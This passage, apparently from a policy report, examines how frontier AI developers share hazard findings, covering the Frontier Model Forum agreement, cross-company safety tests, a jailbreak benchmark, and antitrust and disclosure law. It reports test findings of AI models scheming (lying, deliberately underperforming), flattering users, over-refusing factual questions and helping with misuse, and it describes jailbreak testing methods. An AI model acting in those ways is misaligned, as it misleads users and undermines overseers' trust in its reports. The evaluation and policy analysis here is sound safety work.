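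Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic about sharing. In their model, firms compete for customers who care about security, and sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. They found that larger firms gain more from sharing. They also found that sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, which is surprising because one might expect close competitors to be the least willing to help each other.

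The two models differ mainly in whether better security earns a firm anything in the market. For AI developers, that probably depends on the hazard. Business customers will pay for a model that outsiders can't easily hijack, so the optimistic result may apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Tests of biological risk win few sales, so the free-riding in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model seems to fit them better. The finding about size doesn't necessarily conflict with the table above, since a firm can have the most customers to protect without having the most advanced model.

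### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main standing exchange between frontier developers began in March 2025, when every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that sharing is voluntary, limited to members, and aimed at managing a narrow set of risks to national security and public safety. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tested briefings based on members' own publications, for example by alerting researchers at other companies to several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. Starting with published material made sense because the company sharing it gave up very little.

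The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and ways of tampering with training data.
- Threats to the models themselves, such as who might try to steal or manipulate one and how they would go about it.
- Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

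Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive from one another only for certain purposes. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine, all related to safety or security. A member may, for instance, use a rival's warning to design a better evaluation, strengthen its filters, or look for the same flaw in its own systems. It may also use the information to create training data that closes a known safety gap. These restrictions should make sharing less risky for the member that shares, but it can't see what goes into a rival's training runs, so it has to trust the rival to follow them.

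*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update on the first year of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, reports that members have shared the kinds of information it covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks, and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or hacking that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. Shared evaluation datasets are close to what advocates of sharing hope for, although the Forum hasn't said who contributed to them or how many members use them.

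None of the examples is a capability result, which fits the prediction that attack warnings are easier to exchange, although members may have shared some capability results too. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and the company that reports it usually plans to fix it anyway.

The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether a member can keep receiving warnings while contributing none, how quickly a member has to pass on a discovery, or what happens to one that misuses a rival's information. In the repeated-exchange model, these rules would largely determine whether sharing lasts. The Forum reports that the exchange has produced real safety improvements at its members, but it gives no figures or specific cases. Members also fund the Forum, so it has a reason to present the exchange as a success. The drug companies' eTOX project, by contrast,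 published counts of the studies and compounds in its database. Outsiders would learn a lot from a yearly count of warnings in each category and the typical delay before members received them, and publishing these figures would probably reveal very little sensitive information.

Only the six members have signed. xAI, now SpaceX's AI arm, hasn't, and neither have the leading Chinese developers or smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral. Someone who finds a jailbreak can try it on any of these companies' models, whether or not the companies were warned. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for federal rules on frontier models to cover competitors that are behind them, including Meta and xAI. A leading company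 loses less by opening up to scrutiny if its rivals must do the same.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic tests of 2025

The most open exchange so far took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's half. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

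Both companies mainly examined how the models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive users or give in to pressure. OpenAI said it did not attempt full threat modelling or estimates of real-world risk. The exercise therefore left out the most sensitive hazard evaluations, such as those for biological weapons. The table gives some of the main findings.

| Test | Tester | Finding |
|---|---|---|
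| Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks, using 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each | OpenAI | The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
| Difficult factual questions without web browsing | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers |
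| Scheming, such as lying or deliberately underperforming | OpenAI | Average rates were below 25%; o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest |
| Willingness to help with misuse | Anthropic | o3 was the most robust; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often |
| Sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with the user too readily | Anthropic | Every model except o3 showed some |

The scheming figure comes from Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, which says the test used 13 scenarios written by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's half, the weaker models' cooperation with misuse included giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* covers the sycophancy result.

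These numbers don't support a ranking of the two companies. OpenAI took many of its test conversations from red-team exercises against its own models and replayed them to Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. This probably made Claude look better on some tests than it would have against testers who adapted to it. On the jailbreak test, the automated grader made Claude look worse. OpenAI's staff read through the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. The grader often went wrong when a model refused a request subtly rather than bluntly, and it made more of these errors on Claude's answers.

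OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice the extent of this problem if it had tested only its own models. A company that tests a rival's model can therefore learn about the test, while the rival learns about the model. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models did. Results from two companies' tests are better evidence for this than either company's results alone.

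OpenAI described how several of its internal tests work, printed sample prompts, and showed where its grader fails. Anthropic revealed which behaviours it looks for, including unusual ones such as whistleblowing and what it called "bizarre behavior". Both let a direct competitor publish their products' faults. But these disclosures risked little by the standards of frontier AI, because the models were months old and any customer could have run similar tests. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 three weeks before it published the report, which it used to point out that the new model did better on several of the weaknesses. Neither company tested an unreleased model, where a warning would have been most useful and disclosure most damaging to the developer.

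*OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) describes the effort as a way to find blind spots in each company's own testing. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder in the title, considered this kind of collaboration increasingly important. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common tools would make repeating them even easier.

### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't conclude

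In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to formalizing their testing of each other's models. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on the talks. OpenAI was then reconsidering its safety strategy, partly because of its employees' fears. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that article, gives the main terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

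OpenAI and Anthropic apparently never signed the proposed deal to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the deal reached the contract stage and that the companies then abandoned it for unknown reasons. This account is third-hand, and neither the companies nor The Information's published summary explains why the deal failed.

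The failure is puzzling because the terms look cautious. They covered the same kind of access as the 2025 exercise, which the companies had already carried out. A contract would have made the arrangement more dependable, which in the repeated-exchange model means a higher d. But it might also have made each round riskier for the companies. A company with a contractual duty to accept a rival's tests can't skip a round when it has an awkward result, and if it later released a dangerous model, it would hold a written warning from a competitor. Ehsan also mentions distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A tester collects many such answers, and the promise not to keep data would have addressed that worry only if each company trusted the other to honour it.

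The idea has since gained support. Elon Musk made a similar proposal in September, and Ehsan reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, praised cross-testing warmly. But public endorsement does not commit these companies to anything, and a repeat of the 2025 exercise would be more convincing evidence of their support.

### A shared jailbreak benchmark

Developers can avoid some of the difficulties of a direct exchange if a neutral organisation builds and holds the test. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities, did this for jailbreaks in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, but none who gives Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta as an employer.

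The benchmark measures how much worse a model behaves when someone tries to get past its safeguards. The researchers chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, including violent crime, hate and indiscriminate weapons. They gave each model the plain prompts, then gave it the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Several AI graders marked the responses, after the researchers had calibrated them against human judgments. The main result is the resilience gap:

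resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain prompts − share of safe responses under attack.

Across eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero if every model counts equally. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues warn that this might reflect real robustness, a failure to understand the rewritten prompts, grading errors, or a tendency to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

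MLCommons publishes its methods and overall results but withholds the attack prompts, templates, rewriting procedures, code and detailed settings. It keeps the evidence for approved auditors and trusted researchers to review. The secrecy guards against misuse and against training on the test, but a developer with a poor score can't reproduce the result from the publication alone and has to trust that MLCommons measured it properly. That could matter a good deal, because the researchers found that AI graders tended to mark safe responses as unsafe.

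All eight models in the benchmark are open-weight, so anyone can download them. No developer had to reveal anything about a secret model, much as drug companies could compare kidney tests using well-known poisons. The benchmark therefore shows that companies can cooperate on a safety test when they give up little by doing so, but not that they would submit their most advanced models to one. It also covers only single text prompts, not long conversations or models that use tools, where some of the most serious risks arise.

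### Testing without revealing either side's secrets

Sharing would be easier if a company could test a rival's model without revealing its questions or seeing more of the model than it needed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as a case where an evaluator needs something that the model's owner wants to keep from it. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something that the evaluator wants to keep secret.

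Model owners want to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its design, its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators often need some of this information, or a version of the model without safeguards. They also want to protect their own test questions and methods, because an owner that sees the questions could train the model on them. But the owner may need to see some of the questions, for instance to check a bad score or fix the flaw behind it.

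Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect evaluators poorly. Someone who tests a model through the owner's API sends every question to the owner's computers. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Rivals that test each other's models both face this problem, because each sends its questions to the other. When OpenAI tested Claude in 2025, its prompts went to Anthropic's API.

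A company can deal with this through promises, such as the unsigned 2026 agreement's promises not to keep data. It can also give the test and the model access to a neutral third party, but that party then becomes an attractive target for thieves. Bucknall and colleagues explore technical options using special hardware and cryptography. In one hardware approach, the owner loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions into a sealed area of a chip, which releases only the outputs both have agreed to. Cryptographic methods can let two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, but they are usually far slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious drawback for very large models.

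Even if the sealed system worked perfectly, releasing only a score would prevent anyone from reading the model's answers and noticing grading errors. OpenAI discovered its grading errors by reading Claude's responses, so a fully private version of the 2025 exercise might have produced a misleading gap between the companies' models. As a compromise, the system could release a small random sample of answers along with the score. Both companies would lose some secrecy, but they could estimate how often the grader had made a mistake.

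### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body that could make these exchanges more regular. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected it to need a large budget, mostly from industry, for technical staff and computing power. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three had been discussing it for several weeks.

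The companies had first wanted to involve the government, but a draft White House order stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

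李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* describes the plans in more detail. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should run its own tests. CAISI already does some of this work for the US government, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

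Common standards could make hazard results more comparable, and auditors could detect when a member withheld something. In the repeated-exchange model, a higher chance of detection allows sharing to last even between fairly impatient firms. The Authority might also be a natural place to keep private test sets. But nothing in the reported plans would require members to give one another their results or methods.

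Membership could be a problem too. The organisers didn't expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but might add them later if their models became capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Joint action by those companies is also legally sensitive. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have already sued several of them over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one.

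The Authority's power over its members is also uncertain. The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, but according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they haven't said how the new body would enforce its rules. FINRA's power comes largely from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. A developer that left the Standards Authority because its lead had grown too valuable to share could keep selling its models.

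## Whether antitrust law stops developers from sharing

Lawyers may advise two developers against exchanging hazard findings even when both want to, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In the United States, the government can sue violators, or prosecute them in the worst cases, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. But antitrust law doesn't explain why a developer withholds results from the public or from a government tester, since sharing its own results with them requires no agreement with a rival.

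Much of the debate is about developers exchanging hazard data, such as a warning about a jailbreak or a test for biological risk, or agreeing to delay releases so that none loses ground by taking longer over safety. Agreements to delay releases carry far more legal risk, and arguments about them often don't apply to exchanging hazard data.

### How the law treats agreements between competitors

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat certain agreements as illegal whatever their motive or effect, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually works as follows:

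1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.
4. If the case is still open, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

An agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a limit on output. Schnabel and Crane warn in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, August 2026) that even a joint decision to offer new models only to trusted customers at first could be illegal per se. They add that public safety is a weak defence under the rule of reason too.

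The leading case on this is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

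Developers that exchange hazard data rarely need such a defence. Courts generally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, unless the exchange is part of something like a price-fixing scheme. A firm that warns a rival about a jailbreak still competes with that rival on price, quality and launch date, and customers get a safer product.

Sharing data that reveals a competitor's plans is riskier. For example, a disappointing score on an unreleased model may lead a rival to delay its launch. That might benefit the firm that shared the score, but customers would wait longer for a better model. Antitrust risk therefore seems greatest for some of the results that developers already have commercial reasons to keep secret. The table gives a rough ranking, though courts have had little chance to test it in cases involving AI developers.

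| What the developers do | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange threat models, marking guides or results for old models | Low | These reveal little about prices or plans |
| Warn one another about jailbreaks | Low | Each firm decides for itself how to respond |
| Exchange signs that a customer is copying their models | Low to moderate | This helps stop abuse, but the customer may be a competitor |
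| Exchange scores for unreleased models | Moderate | Each firm may feel less pressure to launch or improve |
| Agree to refuse service to a suspected copier | High | This resembles a boycott |
| Agree to delay or restrict releases | Highest | This resembles a limit on output |

### The case that the law deters sharing

Schnabel and Crane accept that developers can presumably share some security information legally, but argue that nobody can be sure how much. Legality depends on the facts of each exchange, so a company's lawyers have to review it, and a busy researcher who has found a flaw may not bother to ask. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of collaboration. Schnabel and Crane also quote a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour (a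 legal rule that protects a defined kind of conduct from suits or penalties), cautious legal teams would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with rivals.

The uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and weren't about AI, but lawyers could use them to see how the agencies would assess a joint project. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement.

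A small legal risk can be enough to stop an exchange that is probably lawful. If a warning has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $500 million, the expected cost is $500,000, which may be more than the warning is worth to the company that sends it. In the earlier model of repeated exchange, a firm gains b from each finding it receives and loses c from each one it gives. If giving a finding also has an expected legal cost of k, sharing can last only when d, the weight a firm puts on the next round, is at least (c + k)/b. With b at 5 and c at 2, the minimum d is 0.4 without legal risk and 0.6 when k is 1, and sharing can't last once k reaches 3.

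Events since 2024 suggest that antitrust law doesn't deter every kind of exchange. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement a few months after the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. But the Forum's agreement took about a year to prepare. The law seems to slow exchanges down and to favour formal programmes over quick calls between researchers. The delay matters much more for a new jailbreak, which attackers may already be using, than for a shared test that takes months to build.

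The off-the-record remarks are also hard to weigh, because a company that would rather keep its findings to itself can blame its lawyers, and outsiders can't check. Schnabel and Crane say that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They are not neutral on the remedy, since their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, developed a proposal for legislation and advised the sponsors of the bill now before Congress.

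### Distillation as a test case

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can help separate legal obstacles from commercial ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed evidence in early 2026 that Chinese developers were distilling their models on a large scale, often using deception to get access. The American companies all lose when someone copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to help one another stop it. If they still don't cooperate, the law is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a failure to share biological tests.

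Distillation is also a safety problem. A distilled copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards, and if the copier releases it for anyone to download, no company can monitor how people use it. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6.

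Pooling data should make copying easier to detect. Suppose three developers each investigate any group of accounts that sends them more than 10,000 suspicious requests a day, and a copier sends 9,000 a day to each. None of the three would investigate, but together they would see 27,000 requests. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts give identical codes, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other.

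Reports seem to conflict on whether developers are working together against distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. In June, Meserole told a House subcommittee that antitrust law had forced the Forum's members to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Schnabel and Crane, who quote this testimony, conclude that American companies aren't collaborating to stop distillation.

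These accounts are consistent if detecting distillation and countering it are separate activities. Bloomberg's sources described detection, and Meserole agreed that the members had discussed it, though cautiously. One company can tell another which network addresses look suspicious, and the second can decide for itself whether to close the accounts. But if they agreed that neither would serve a certain customer, a court might treat that as a boycott, particularly since the customer could be a competing AI developer. Discussions of how to counter distillation naturally lead to such agreements. Schnabel and Crane's conclusion is too broad, because some collaboration had begun, but the law does seem to have kept that collaboration narrow.

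Meserole speaks for the companies, which would benefit from legal protection, but his requests in written testimony are fairly modest (Meserole, 2026). He asks for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export control law, and says guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wants to know when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to government agencies. Clarifying antitrust law would leave the questions about export controls and public access open.

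Companies that cooperate against distillation are trying to hinder competitors, which is one of the things antitrust law polices. A warning about a biological jailbreak hinders no competitor, so sharing it should carry less legal risk. But developers also have less motive to share hazard evaluations. They pushed ahead with detecting distillation despite the legal worries because copying costs them money, and even a smaller legal risk might deter them from sharing a biological test that wins no customers. Concerns about distillation may also give developers a new excuse for secrecy. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) favours sharing threat intelligence, and warns that intellectual property concerns must not become a reason to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks.

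### The case that existing law leaves enough room

In September 2026, OpenAI was discussing with Anthropic and Google what became the plan for a Standards Authority. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he pointed to airlines as an industry whose companies help one another on safety. His statement is evidence that OpenAI's legal department was willing to proceed. But OpenAI could hardly have said otherwise in public, since admitting that it needed a waiver would have cast doubt on talks it was already holding. Schnabel and Crane count OpenAI among the developers whose past calls for government action suggested that antitrust worries were a barrier.

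Independent experts mostly agree that no exemption is necessary. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey asking antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another opposed an exemption but accepted that fear of the law might discourage some useful conduct without one.

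The survey is informal, quoting seven unnamed respondents without giving the total number. It covered only an exemption for coordinating releases, which is riskier than exchanging test methods. Experts who see no need for that exemption would presumably see even less need for one to exchange test methods, although some may have opposed it because they don't want developers to coordinate releases at all. One respondent, for example, preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

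Developers that want more certainty have several options under existing law:

- **A business review letter.** The companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.
- **Notification of a joint research venture.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to actual losses, instead of three times that amount.
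- **A standard-setting body.** One of the Chamber's respondents thought such a body might deal with safety concerns within current law.

The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks developers have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

Schnabel and Crane object that these routes are too slow and formal. The agencies often take months to answer, and the notification procedure generally isn't available for cooperation without a formal contract. This objection is strong for urgent warnings but weaker for standing programmes. A group could ask for one letter covering the kinds of data it planned to share, the people who would see them and the limits on their use, and then exchange individual findings without asking again. The same approach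 could work for a library of biological tests or a pool of control-group scores.

A favourable letter wouldn't prevent lawsuits by customers, competitors or states. Consumers, who don't need the government's permission to sue, have already done so over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Guidance would therefore reduce the legal cost, k, but not remove it. By August 2026 the agencies had issued none for AI security, even though the Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

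### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

Critics of an antitrust exemption worry that large developers would use it against smaller ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of AI development and for rivals to be allowed to coordinate it. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports the response of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations would shield them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration reacted similarly to AI companies that sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

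This suspicion has some basis. One of the Chamber's respondents noted a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A joint slowdown would also benefit the leading companies, which could keep selling their existing models without being overtaken.

Exchanging hazard data could also favour incumbents, though less directly. If the largest developers built the best tests together, and regulators or customers then began to expect those tests, a start-up without access would be at a disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. A group could solve much of this problem by giving outsiders the finished tests on reasonable terms, as drug companies in effect did when the FDA let any developer use the kidney biomarkers.

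Ferguson and the administration were responding to proposals for a slowdown, and their objections are much weaker against sharing a jailbreak warning. Advocates of an exemption often cite the need to share warnings when arguing for a law that would also protect joint delays. Politicians who support sharing warnings but distrust joint delays have to decide whether to accept both.

### What the 2026 bill would protect

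The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which a bipartisan group introduced on 23 July 2026, covers both acts but treats them differently. According to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, it would apply to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
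- AI substantially helping someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI causing serious disruption to critical infrastructure.
- AI substantially reducing people's ability to oversee, evaluate, control or shut it down.
- AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- Unauthorised access to AI that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

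The first protection covers exchanging information or assistance about these risks. Assistance includes data, software, hardware and staff, and the permitted purposes include identifying, evaluating and testing a risk. Developers could therefore share a test for biological risks and its grader, or lend a rival the staff who built the test. Tests for models that deceive their overseers would probably qualify under the fourth risk. Tests for sycophancy or made-up facts, which were part of the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, probably wouldn't qualify.

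The second protection covers agreements to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI. Companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn that several companies had agreed to hold back their models.

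Both protections come with conditions. Companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill would let an insubstantial part of the action serve other ends. A company that received information would lose protection unless it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall.

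These conditions would make the exemption harder to abuse, but also less reassuring to a cautious lawyer. A company would raise the exemption as a defence after being sued, so it could still face an expensive case. The purpose test would be easiest to pass for threat models and jailbreak warnings, which already carry little antitrust risk. It would be harder to pass for elicitation techniques, because they can also improve products, and a recipient might struggle to show that its product teams never used them. The bill would probably help least with the know-how that developers are already most reluctant to share.

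It might not fully settle the distillation case either. The protection for exchanging information doesn't cover boycotts, price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging price and cost information. Developers clearly could tell one another about suspicious accounts, but an agreement to cut off a customer might count as a boycott. They could perhaps rely on the second protection, which covers limits on the use of AI and doesn't have the same list of exclusions, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

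Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. In mid-September, Claims Journal reported an unnamed source's claim that the bill's text was now part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) also reported, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that provision has survived the negotiations.

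### What the 2015 cybersecurity law achieved

The bill has a precedent in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats, especially with competitors, because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies issued a statement that antitrust law did not, and should not, block legitimate sharing. Twenty months later Congress went further, declaring in the 2015 act that companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange certain cybersecurity information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. The 2026 bill uses much the same wording.

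Just Security says that the 2015 law may have changed little about what was legal but made the rules far clearer. It is less certain whether companies shared more as a result. The law also protects them from other kinds of liability and from some public disclosure of what they share, so even a clear increase in sharing wouldn't show how much the antitrust clause contributed.

Congress has let the cyber information-sharing law lapse twice, which provides a rough test of its importance. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) dates the lapses to 1 October to 12 November 2025 and 31 January to 3 February 2026. If the legal protection were essential, sharing should have fallen sharply, at least during the first lapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange threat data, told Roll Call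 that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension.

Daniel's remark is one person's impression, unsupported by figures. The lapses were also short, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law, or because they had built up habits and contracts in the ten years it was in force. AI developers have had much less time to build either. The lapses are therefore better evidence of whether sharing survives a brief loss of protection than of whether protection helps sharing start.

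Business groups are more worried. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 of them, including the Chamber of Commerce, told Congress that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the information-sharing law provides. They argued that this matters more now that AI can find and exploit software flaws quickly. They want a ten-year renewal, which is in the House version of the defence bill but not the Senate's. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop what he sees as federal threats to free speech.

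DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress has for now extended the law only to 11 December 2026. Even a long renewal would do little for most hazard evaluations. The law predates generative AI and doesn't specifically address it. It might cover a warning that hackers are trying to steal a model, but a test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon has little to do with cybersecurity.

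## Whether regulation draws out evaluation results or discourages testing

Antitrust law limits only developers' agreements and communications with one another. Other laws can order a developer to disclose its results to a government or to the public. But since the 1980s, economists have warned that a duty to publish test results may lead companies to run fewer tests, because they can't be made to disclose results they don't have.

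### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) found that a seller may test a product before selling it when disclosing the results is optional, yet choose not to test when disclosure is compulsory.

Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being good, and so worth 100 to buyers, and a 20% chance of being worthless. Without a test, even the maker doesn't know which it is, and buyers will pay the average value, 80. If the law requires makers to publish every test result, a maker that tests can charge 100 in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest, which also averages 80. The maker can get 80 without testing, so a test that costs anything isn't worth running.

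The result is very different if disclosure is optional and buyers can't see whether the maker ran a test. Let s be the price of a product with no published result, and k the cost of the test:

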